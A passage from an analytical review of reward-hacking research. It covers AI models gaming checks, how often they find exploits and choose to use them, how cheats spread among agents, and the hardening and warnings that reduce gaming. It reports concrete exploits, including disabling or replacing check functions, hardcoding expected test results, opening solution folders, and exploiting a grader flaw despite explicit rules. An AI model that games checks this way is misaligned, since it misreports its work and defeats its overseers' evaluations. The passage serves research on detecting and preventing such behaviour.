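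The evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with one algorithm on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three starting models, so they are not fully independent. A larger model might also find exploits that fit none of the 14 patterns, and exposure can't predict an exploit that nobody has listed.

### Exploits that are harder to carry out

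In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed the judge instead of the starting model. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a specific layout. They tried four features on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. They suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the model to discover during training.

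The model picked up a feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. This may be because training that strengthens a good answer also strengthens the other features in it. If so, learning to give good answers can make an exploit easier to pick up, even if nothing rewards the exploit itself.

Once the model had discovered the feature, its use usually grew quickly. The exception was a rigid layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the layout's use from 20% to 30% of answers took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The model's ability to produce the layout seems to have limited its use more than the size of the bonus. GRPO may partly explain why a larger bonus made so little difference, because it divides rewards by their spread within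 each group, which can cancel much of the increase. These explanations are tentative because only six runs succeeded.

When Wang and colleagues leaked the answers to mathematics problems in one test, disguising an answer as a short calculation delayed the exploit, but the model still learned to use it. If the extra steps made early attempts to use the leaked answer fail more often, fewer attempts would have earned a reward, which would explain the delay. Once the model could do the calculation reliably, the extra steps no longer mattered, because a correct answer earned the same reward however much work it took. The result might have been different if long answers had earned a smaller reward.

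RL differs from the economists' models, where effort itself lowers the agent's utility. Effort affects RL training only if it changes the reward or the chance of earning it. The difficulty of honest work matters mainly because harder work fails more often, and the same is true of complicated exploits.

### Gaming examples in the training data

Lyu and colleagues deliberately put the patterns into their experiment, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gaming examples got into the training data by accident. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file that states the problem and another that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It earns the reward if the check passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the problem into an easier one, or disable the check. The researchers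 could always tell which it had done because they tested every solution against the original problem.

They first trained eight models with RL alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the check. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could have edited the same files.

The researchers then prepared the models for RL by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common, they kept only solutions that passed the check. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and cheating also passes the check, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) contained cheating.

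After fine-tuning, the models still gamed in almost none of their attempts. During RL, however, several that had previously stayed honest learned to game, often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up gaming in 96% of attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Khalifa and colleagues also repeated the training without the gaming examples. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy they tried. So the gaming examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, led to the gaming.

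They also varied the share of gaming examples while keeping each set at 2,000 examples. Three small models started gaming sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three shares, which suggests that the examples mainly affected how soon the model picked up the exploit during training. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share, but reached about 45% or more with the larger shares. The extra examples may also have made that model more willing to game, or honest solutions may have become established in the 5% version before the exploit could spread.

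### A method or a willingness

*Countdown-Code* has evidence that the gaming examples both taught the models a particular exploit and made them more likely to exploit whatever they found.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on o4-mini's examples nearly always gamed the task by disabling the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, always changed the problem's target instead. This suggests that the larger model learned a specific method from the examples. But the models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

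Khalifa and colleagues then tested some of the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model could game by writing the expected results of the visible tests into its program. Among the solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Because this exploit differs from the one in the examples, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards and not just a technique.

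That conclusion is plausible, but the increase came from fine-tuning and RL together. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from only 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. The models had probably already learned about writing test results into a program, so a greater tendency to use a familiar method would be enough to explain the result. Another language model classified which solutions were gaming, and its labels showed only moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

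A better test teaches a model some exploits and then measures how often it uses others, with and without a request to look for them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, did this with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. It fine-tuned models on 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

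If the 35% measures what each model could find and carry out, GPT-OSS used about 70% of its opportunities without being asked, and Qwen used less than 15%. After fine-tuning, the two models had about the same ability to find exploits but differed greatly in willingness. These percentages are approximate, because a model may also search less when nobody asks it to look for exploits. Even so, training on examples of gaming seems to have affected willingness differently in the two model families.

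### When training fails to produce gaming

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning only because RL hadn't worked. It first used RL to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on problems whose descriptions contained enough hints to work out the exploits. Under several training set-ups, the models learned to game the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Part of the measured gap between the weak checks and a secure one came from honest solutions with bugs that the weak checks missed, so actual gaming was even rarer than the gap suggested.

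Qwen 3 models can learn to game. In *Steering RL Training*, an even smaller one, Qwen3-4B, was trained to solve programming problems, and the exploit was to replace the function that checked its solution. Nobody told the model that it could do this, although the prompt mentioned the function's name. The model learned to game in every observed run without a countermeasure, usually after 80 to 100 steps. It gamed or tried to game in 0.09% of attempts before training, and gamed in 79% of test cases afterwards.

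At 256 answers per step, 0.09% is about one attempt every four steps. Even if every attempt had succeeded, the exposure would have been only 0.23, far below the 1.92 at which exploits began to spread rapidly in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, so 1.92 isn't a general threshold. The learning rate and problem difficulty also affect how quickly an exploit spreads.

The result may differ from EleutherAI's because the exploits were different. In *Steering RL Training*, one trick worked on every problem, so each reward made the same behaviour more likely. EleutherAI used 26 kinds of exploit, and a trick that worked on one problem often failed on the next, so the rewards were spread over many rare behaviours. EleutherAI suspects that learning to game one problem tends not to make Qwen 3 models more likely to game others. If so, each exploit would have to become common separately.

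In a later project, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploits and tracked its behaviour on others. Early on, successful exploits looked accidental. Of 56 at one early stage, about 63% came after reasoning that never mentioned cheating or exploits. At a later stage, only 17% of 192 did. The exploits that appeared late also tended to be more complicated. The project used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what happens in RL, but the results fit the idea that a model games by chance at first and deliberately only later.

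Other researchers have made exploits easier to discover by teaching models about them in advance. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses programming tasks with three known exploits. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the researchers taught the models about these exploits before RL, as Anthropic had in an earlier experiment. They add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits in RL without such teaching or a prompt.

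Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5. They didn't tell the models about any exploits, but they started with tasks chosen to encourage exploration. Both models found exploits fairly easily and learned to use many of them. Kimi was harder to train into gaming, partly because it gamed less at the start, although the researchers also had trouble finding good training settings for it.

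The trained models also gamed more often in some unfamiliar environments, but they didn't search very hard for new exploits, and often stopped after trying the first one they thought of. In one maze task, a model could find the file containing the reward function by searching the filesystem. It rarely looked, but when it found the file, it gamed the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov think the training taught a collection of methods and a mild readiness to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They add that a small penalty on long answers during training might have discouraged the models from exploring.

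## Experiments on trained models: harder honest work and disclosed exploits

Training changed both the skills and the inclinations of Yudelson and Ivanov's models, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the task given to a trained model. If they make honest work harder and leave the exploits alone, a rise in gaming would support the claim that models game proxies when it takes less effort than honest work. They can also show the model an exploit while keeping the work the same. More gaming would then suggest that the model had been failing to find an exploit. Researchers have tried both, but each change affected more than one thing.

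### Harder versions of the same tasks

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, in which o3 copied its answers from a metadata file, has a standard and a hard version of every task. Thaman built 24 steps in four families: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing datasets from fragments. The agent works on each step with a command line and a Python interpreter. The grader recomputes the answers where the agent can't reach them. A separate set of rules searches the agent's logs for exploits, such as reading the grader's files or faking the output of a skipped step.

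The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more awkward inputs and stricter output formats. According to Thaman, the exploits stayed the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

All 13 models gamed more on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase isn't statistically significant alone, but if each model's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would have been 1 in 8,192. Thaman concludes that models, even those whose training normally keeps them from gaming, turn to exploits once honest work becomes complex enough relative to the shortcut.

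### Longer work as a source of opportunities

That conclusion assumes that the exploits were equally available in both versions. But an agent that makes 23 tool calls sees more of its surroundings than one that makes 12, so it has more chances to stumble on an exploit. Suppose every tool call carries the same small chance of leading the agent to an exploit that it then uses. If the agent games in a share g of runs with 12 calls, it will game in a share

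1 − (1 − g)^(23/12)

of runs with 23 calls. The last column of the table gives this prediction for eight of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Predicted from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
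| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

For the models that already gamed fairly often, the extra calls could account for nearly all of the increase, so these models' results are weak evidence that the difficulty of honest work matters in itself.

Among models that seldom gamed on standard tasks, however, gaming rates rose by much more than the extra calls predict. Each of these low starting rates rests on a handful of runs, but all six models that started below 1% show the same pattern. This is roughly what we would expect if training had given them an aversion to gaming that works like a fixed penalty, which hard enough work can outweigh. If the aversion only multiplied the chance of gaming by a constant, harder tasks should have raised every model's rate by about the same factor, provided the models found exploits equally often and saved equal effort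 by using them. Instead, the rate grew 1.6-fold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 6.5-fold for DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model but differ in their later training.

The hard versions may have given an agent more exploits as well as more work, because they had more decoys. In describing the hardened environment, Thaman lists decoys, along with cached answers, among the things an agent could misuse.

Thaman also had agents complete chains of up to seven tasks, in which each task needed the previous one's output. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A constant chance of gaming per tool call would produce a steadier increase. Thaman notes that the fifth task in each family is the first whose result agents can't check, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. Agents may be less inclined to keep working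 honestly when they can't tell whether they have succeeded. But the fifth task may also offer different exploits, so the jump isn't clean evidence about the effect of harder honest work either.

### When in a run agents turn to an exploit

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put a folder containing the reference solution and the tests into each of 89 command-line tasks. Agents opened the folder more often on harder tasks, but half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the run. If longer work mattered mainly because it gave agents more chances, first openings should be spread fairly evenly over the run. The folder was easy to notice at the start, so additional work added few new chances to find it.

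*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found that exploits came later. The median first attempt was 60% of the way through a run, although the weaknesses were there from the beginning and the agents had started exploring early. Some agents may have needed that long to work out an exploit, while others may have known about one and held off until the honest work went badly. We can't determine which from the timing alone.

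The best evidence against the extra-chances explanation comes from Wordle. In their earlier study of games, Roth and colleagues planted an answer file and a bug in the game's code, then made the game harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to as few as two. Having fewer guesses shortens honest play, and looking through the files doesn't use up guesses. Gaming still rose with difficulty for most models. It also rose in two other puzzles, where the harder versions did require more moves.

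However, a model with only two guesses has more reason to look for another way to win, like the optimizer in the earlier example that searched only when honest work took long enough. The model may read the game's code because it is unlikely to win honestly, and find the bug only as a result. Difficulty would then increase P(find) as well as P(choose | find).

### What hardening changed

Thaman's other intervention, the hardened environment, left the work alone and changed the exploits. It combined four protective measures, which Thaman also tried separately.

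| Measure | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Isolated grader with strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Restricting file access removes routes. Checking each step makes steps harder to fake, because the agent has to produce evidence that it did the work. An isolated, strict grader mostly ensures that an exploit is no longer rewarded. The fall to 0.8% therefore reflects changes in which exploits are available, how much effort they take and whether they are rewarded, so it isn't enough on its own to confirm the claim about effort. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the original rate of 6.5%, so at least two of the measures must have stopped some of the same exploits.

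Task success barely changed after the hardening (83.2% before, 82.8% after), so few of the agents that used the exploit seem to have needed it to produce a correct answer.

### Telling a model about an exploit

A model in training picks up an exploit through repeated exposure, but a trained model may need only a description in the prompt. In one version of the Wordle experiment, the prompt told models where the answer file was. In the next easiest version, a model had to list the files in its home folder to see it. Roth and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it.

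These are the two models that never gamed the task in ten consecutive games of Wordle, probably because they hadn't found the answer file. But the prompt that told them where the file was may also have made them think they were allowed to open it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that partly separate the two explanations. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so extra honest effort couldn't help them pass it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could only cheat, submit a program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem.

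Of 60 agents working alone, 4 cheated. When the researchers showed lone agents a working cheat as a code snippet, without saying where it came from, 12 of 60 cheated. In another experiment, lone agents saw no cheat, but their instructions included a sentence saying that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that didn't see it.

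So a sentence that revealed no exploit had a larger effect than a working example of one. The result also shows that at least 44% of the agents could devise a cheat unaided. If the sentence didn't make them search harder, the agents without it could presumably have found a cheat about as often, yet only 6% of them cheated, at most about one in seven of those who could have. For this model and this kind of exploit, a lack of available exploits was not the main reason the gaming rate was low.

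The comparison is imperfect because the agents who didn't see the sentence were in teams whose shared record was still empty, while the agents who saw it worked alone. This probably matters little, since lone agents without the sentence had cheated at about the same rate in the first experiment.

The other, more serious weakness is that the snippet may have been an unconvincing example. In a later experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents, while only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. When a real agent's cheat appeared in a team's record, with no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated. Showing agents an exploit can evidently have a very large effect, at least when the example looks like a teammate's work.

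### Method and permission

Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spreads. First, an example of cheating shows the agent code that passes the faulty test, which every honest program fails. Second, if the system has accepted a teammate's cheat, the agent may conclude that the rule against cheating isn't serious.

To test the permission explanation, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents were far more likely to copy the cheat when it was labeled accepted than when it was labeled rejected or had no label. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record included an added line about an audit reversing the acceptance. The code was equally visible in both cases, so the difference must come from what the agents chose to do with it.

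Warnings from honest teammates had a similar effect. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat and 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

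But permission can't be the whole explanation. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw these cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the agents (34%) cheated anyway. Only 7% of lone agents cheated without seeing an example, though that figure comes from a different experiment. A rejected cheat gives an agent little reason to think that cheating is allowed, but the agent can still learn from it how to pass the test.

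The relative effects of the two ingredients differed in other models. With the sentence about how acceptance worked and no cheats in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, but only 9% of GPT-4.1 agents did. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised these rates to 96% and 86%. The sentence alone therefore made little difference for GPT-4.1. However, the example was labeled as accepted, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the code and how much from its approval.

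A third possible explanation is that the agent learns from the sentence about acceptance that its work only has to pass the faulty test to be accepted. An agent that wants its work accepted then has more reason to pass the test, even if it still believes that cheating is wrong. In the economists' models, this would be a higher payment for the proxy. Vaid looked for more direct evidence of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a measure of its internal activity that was 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when the prompt explicitly allowed cheating. The measure was 0.49 when the record contained an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it contained the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

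Agents also cheated more when they saw honest work fail. When agents saw a record of six honest teammates whose programs had all failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. These agents hadn't seen anyone cheat, only that honest programs weren't passing, so this result is closer to the first kind of experiment, where researchers made honest work harder.

### Disclosure with a prohibition

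Roth and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings about an exploit backfire, as they should if knowing about it were enough to make agents use it. In their command-line tasks, they added one instruction to the prompt and varied how specific it was. The vaguest version told agents to avoid an unspecified vulnerability. The next mentioned an information leak, the third forbade agents to open files with solutions or tests, and the most specific named the forbidden folder.

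| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Leak mentioned | Kinds of file forbidden | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Four of the five models gamed least, or close to it, when the prompt gave the exploit's exact location. The more specific prompts also made the prohibition clearer, so this shows that a clear rule can outweigh any effect of knowing about an exploit, not that such knowledge has no effect.

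Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed more often under the vague warning than with no warning. The warning may have prompted it to look for the vulnerability, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, the difference could be chance. Even when the prompt named the folder and banned its use, the model opened it in 16.3% of runs, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

### Why a model might ignore an exploit

Claude Opus 5.5 was at the other extreme. In Vaid's experiments, it saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and never cheated. It may have been unable to adapt the cheat to its own program, or unwilling to. Vaid thinks inability is unlikely, because the model reported the faulty test every time, so it had evidently worked out which test was wrong, and it could see working code.

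A low rate is usually harder to interpret. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured how often models adopt a teammate's exploit. They trained two small open models until both regularly gamed an automatic check. One mostly changed how the test results were reported, and the other mostly ended the tests early. They then gave 14 other models three, five or ten of the programs that gamed the check, all written for different problems, and asked them to solve a new one. The prompt said that the examples had passed the automatic grader and didn't forbid cheating, so the models received both a way to cheat and a sign of approval.

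Given ten examples of the reporting exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9% of its programs, and two Gemini models used it in about 77%. Most of the smaller open models stayed below 1%, and so did GPT-5.5, one of the most capable models in the experiment. Hu and colleagues note that a model has to be both able and willing to use an exploit. A small model may fail to recognise the exploit in someone else's code or to adapt it to a new problem, while a strong model may understand it and still not use it.

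Two further experiments help tell these apart. In one, a model whose first program failed could keep revising it while still seeing the examples. In the other, one of the trained models wrote a plan for the problem, sometimes including the exploit, and the second model wrote the program. The table gives results for the reporting exploit.

| Model | Used it on the first attempt, after ten examples | Used it in a later revision, if the first attempt failed | Used it when following a plan |
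|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | 0% | 1.0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only problems on which the model failed at first and gives it several more tries. Still, GPT-5.5 could clearly use the exploit, since it did so in about a quarter of the cases where its first program had failed. Its low initial rate must therefore have reflected a preference for honest work, at least while honest work seemed likely to succeed. The cost claim predicts this, although some of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

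Llama 3.3 70B never copied the exploit from its teammates' programs on the first attempt, but it used the exploit in 16% of cases when following a plan, so it could write the code. It may not have seen how to apply an example from another problem, or it may have been more ready to carry out a plan than to choose the exploit itself. GPT-OSS-120B's rates were low throughout, so the table can't rule out either explanation for that model. Disclosure tests assume, among other things, that the model can carry out the exploit, and this needs a separate check.

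### The form an exploit takes

The effect of disclosing an exploit depends on the exploit. After ten examples of each, Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the reporting exploit in 84.9% of programs but the early-ending one in only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first looks like reusable test equipment, which a programmer might copy without much thought, while the second has no obvious connection to the problem. Some of the models with high rates may therefore have copied the exploit without identifying it as a cheat.

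An exploit's presentation can also change as agents copy from one another. Hu and colleagues arranged chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, the early-ending exploit gained more comments justifying it, and these became more persuasive. Later agents also tended to place it within otherwise normal code. After ten examples of the original version, Qwen3-235B used it in 15.6% of its programs. It used the sixth agent's version in 87.1%. The exploit itself hadn't changed, so the increase came from how the later version looked and what its comments claimed.

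### How one discovery spreads

When agents share their work, the difficulty of honest work also affects how many of them see an exploit. Hu and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a small share x of passing programs contains an exploit, and each agent looks at k passing programs before writing its own.

1. The chance that an agent sees an exploit among the k programs is about kx.
2. If an agent that sees one goes on to use it with probability θ, about kxθ of all new programs contain the exploit.
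3. Agents pass on only programs that pass the check. If honest work succeeds with probability u, the share of exploits among the programs they pass on is about kxθ/u.

Each hand-off therefore multiplies the share of exploits by R = kθ/u, as long as that share is small. An exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is about 0.6 when honest work succeeds 80% of the time and 2 when it succeeds 25%. In the second case, an exploit in one program in 1,000 would reach about 6% of passing programs after six hand-offs. Honest work has become harder and exploits more widely available, although no agent is more willing to use one.

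The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Across the full set of problems, exploits generally became less common from one agent to the next as honest solutions diluted them. On problems that a model usually failed or solved only half the time, exploits persisted in several chains and became more common in some Gemini 3.1 Pro chains.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, an exploit spread among agents even though the researchers had not planted it. Clark describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems. They were told not to cheat and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would be rejected. A shared library automatically published every submission that the grader accepted. After the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them discovered a flaw in the grader. The exploit spread through the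 library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted submissions for the remaining 34 problems.

P(find) seems to have been low until sharing suddenly raised it. Only one agent discovered the exploit independently, but 38 eventually knew about it. Nine of them used it readily, 5 used it after hesitating, and 24 refused and complained about the cheating or tried to stop it. About 37% of the agents who knew about the exploit therefore used it, even though all 38 ran the same model and had the same rule against it.

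According to Clark, some agents changed their minds because the grader kept accepting the false proofs, which suggested that the threatened penalty wouldn't be enforced. Others had failed to finish honest proofs in time, because a problem left the pool as soon as any agent submitted an accepted answer. They had learned the exploit from the library, but other agents' cheating had also reduced what they could expect to gain from honest work. The other 62 agents never learned of the exploit before the problems ran out, so their honesty doesn't show that they would have refused to use it.

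## How a rise in gaming could be divided between the causes

The shared library in the Google DeepMind experiment let researchers count both the agents that knew about the exploit and those that used it. Suppose we had the same information about a weak model and a strong one. The weak model finds an exploit in 20% of attempts and uses it in 30% of those, so its gaming rate is 6%. The strong model finds one in 80% of attempts and uses it in 50% of those, so its gaming rate is 40%. How much of the 34-point rise comes from finding more exploits?

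If the weak model found exploits as often as the strong one but still used them at its own rate, it would game in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of attempts, a rise of 18 points. If it used exploits at the strong model's rate but found no more than before, it would game in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of attempts, a rise of 4 points. The remaining 12 points appear only when both factors change. The strong model finds exploits 60 percentage points more often and is 20 percentage points more likely to use one it finds, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

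| Who gets the joint 12 points | Points credited to finding | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 18 | 53% |
| Half each | 24 | 71% |
| Finding | 30 | 88% |

### Conventions for the joint part

For decades, social scientists have divided up differences like this with the *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, named after a demographer who compared rates between populations and two economists who studied wage gaps. It swaps one group's values for the other's, one factor at a time. Some versions report the joint part separately. Others multiply the change in finding by a choice rate. Using the weak model's rate attributes 53% of the rise to finding, using the strong model's attributes 88%, and using the average of the two attributes 71%.

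The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could change. Finding adds 18 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second, so its share is 24 points, again 71% of the rise. You could also work with ratios. The strong model games 6.67 times as often because it finds exploits 4 times as often and uses them 1.67 times as often. On a logarithmic scale, finding accounts for 73% of the rise and use accounts for the rest.

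Better data can't settle which of these methods is right, because they all use the same gaming rates and differ only in how they divide the rise between the causes. Suppose researchers could build one model that searches like the strong model and chooses like the weak one, and another with the reverse combination. They would observe gaming rates of 24% and 10%, as calculated, and would still have 12 points to assign.

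The practical question of which cause to address often has a definite answer, though. Reducing the strong model's route-finding to the weak model's level would cut its gaming rate from 40% to 10%, while making it choose like the weak model would cut the rate only to 24%. These cuts of 30 and 16 points add up to more than the original rise because each removes the part that requires both causes. A designer should compare the cuts and can ignore how the rise is divided between the causes.

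The calculation also treats finding exploits and choosing them as separate, but part of the strong model's 50% may come from having more of them to choose from.

### What two gaming rates leave open

Researchers usually know only the 6% and the 40%. Many different pairs of factors would produce those rates, including these:

| Weak model, find × choose | Strong model, find × choose | Credit to finding, splitting the joint part |
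|---|---|---|
| 15% × 40% | 100% × 40% | 100% |
| 40% × 15% | 40% × 100% | 0% |
| 10% × 60% | 100% × 40% | 132% |

In the last row, the strong model is less ready to use an exploit than the weak one, and it games more only because it always finds one. Running each model another thousand times would measure the two gaming rates more precisely but wouldn't rule out any row. From a model's gaming rate, we can infer only that neither factor is lower than that rate. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn that symptoms such as gamed evaluations don't show which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms produced them.

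### Buyers who may never have noticed a product

Economists have the same problem with sales figures. A product may sell badly because people dislike it or because they have never heard of it. One approach, which goes back to Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, is to model the set of options that a buyer considers as well as the choice among them:

P(buys j) = Σ P(considers exactly the set C) × P(picks j from C),

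where the sum covers every set C that contains product j. If the only options are honest work and one exploit, and the agent always considers honest work, this reduces to P(find) × P(choose | find). With three exploits there are eight possible sets, so the formula can treat an agent that has found one exploit differently from an agent that has found all three. To use it, researchers need the probability of each set. They have to observe what people considered or make assumptions about it, because many combinations of attention and taste would otherwise fit the same sales.

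Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they like them. Under this assumption, sales that rise with advertising are evidence about awareness. Goeree also assumed that advertising for one computer gives people no information about any other. The model combined sales and advertising figures from 1996 to 1998 with a survey of which media people used.

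Under a standard model, which assumes that buyers knew every computer on sale, the median markup in the industry was about 5%. Under Goeree's model, which allows for limited awareness, it was about 19% in 1998. Apple's PowerBook G3, for example, had excellent reviews but a tiny market share. The standard model could explain that share only if the computer was of low quality and had a markup of around 1%. Under Goeree's model, the share could instead be small because few people knew about the computer, even though those who did liked it, which implied a markup of about 11%. Similarly, someone who assumes that an AI model has found every exploit will attribute a low gaming rate to reluctance, even if the model has found few exploits.

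For AI, the equivalent of Goeree's advertising would change how often a model finds an exploit, but not how ready it is to use the exploit or how much work that takes. Varying whether an answer file is listed among five other files or five hundred might do this, but it is hard to guarantee that only discovery changes. Advertising has a similar problem because it can persuade as well as inform. Goeree notes that separating the two effects is possible in theory but needs suitable variation in the data.

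### Detecting inattention from uneven responses

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, found a way to manage without a variable like advertising. In standard models, if everyone considers every option, responses to prices are symmetric:

∂s_j/∂p_k = ∂s_k/∂p_j,

where s is an option's share of choices and p its price. A dollar on the price of tea sends as many people to coffee as a dollar on coffee sends to tea. Inattention can break this symmetry. Someone with an insurance plan might start looking at alternatives only when their own plan's price goes up. They would then react to a $100 increase in that price but not to a $100 cut in the price of every rival, although both changes make switching equally attractive.

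When attention depends only on the price p₀ of the current plan, the asymmetry reveals how attention changes:

∂ log μ/∂p₀ = (1/s_j) × (∂s_j/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_j),

where μ is the chance that the person considers the alternatives.

An AI agent may behave similarly if it starts with honest work and looks for exploits only when the work gets hard. Suppose its choice between routes depends only on how much longer one takes than the other. The table shows what would happen as the times change, though researchers would see only the last column.

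| Change | P(find) | P(choose given find) | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Exploit takes 10 minutes less | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Honest work takes 10 minutes more | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Both take 2 hours more | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Speeding up the exploit and slowing down the honest work each change the time difference between them by 10 minutes. If the agent already knew about the exploit, both changes would raise gaming equally. Here the gaming rate is 24% when the exploit is faster and 36% when the honest work is slower, so slower honest work must have made the agent find the exploit 1.5 times as often. The Wordle experiment didn't measure this effect, and its harder games may have made models search more as well as choose differently.

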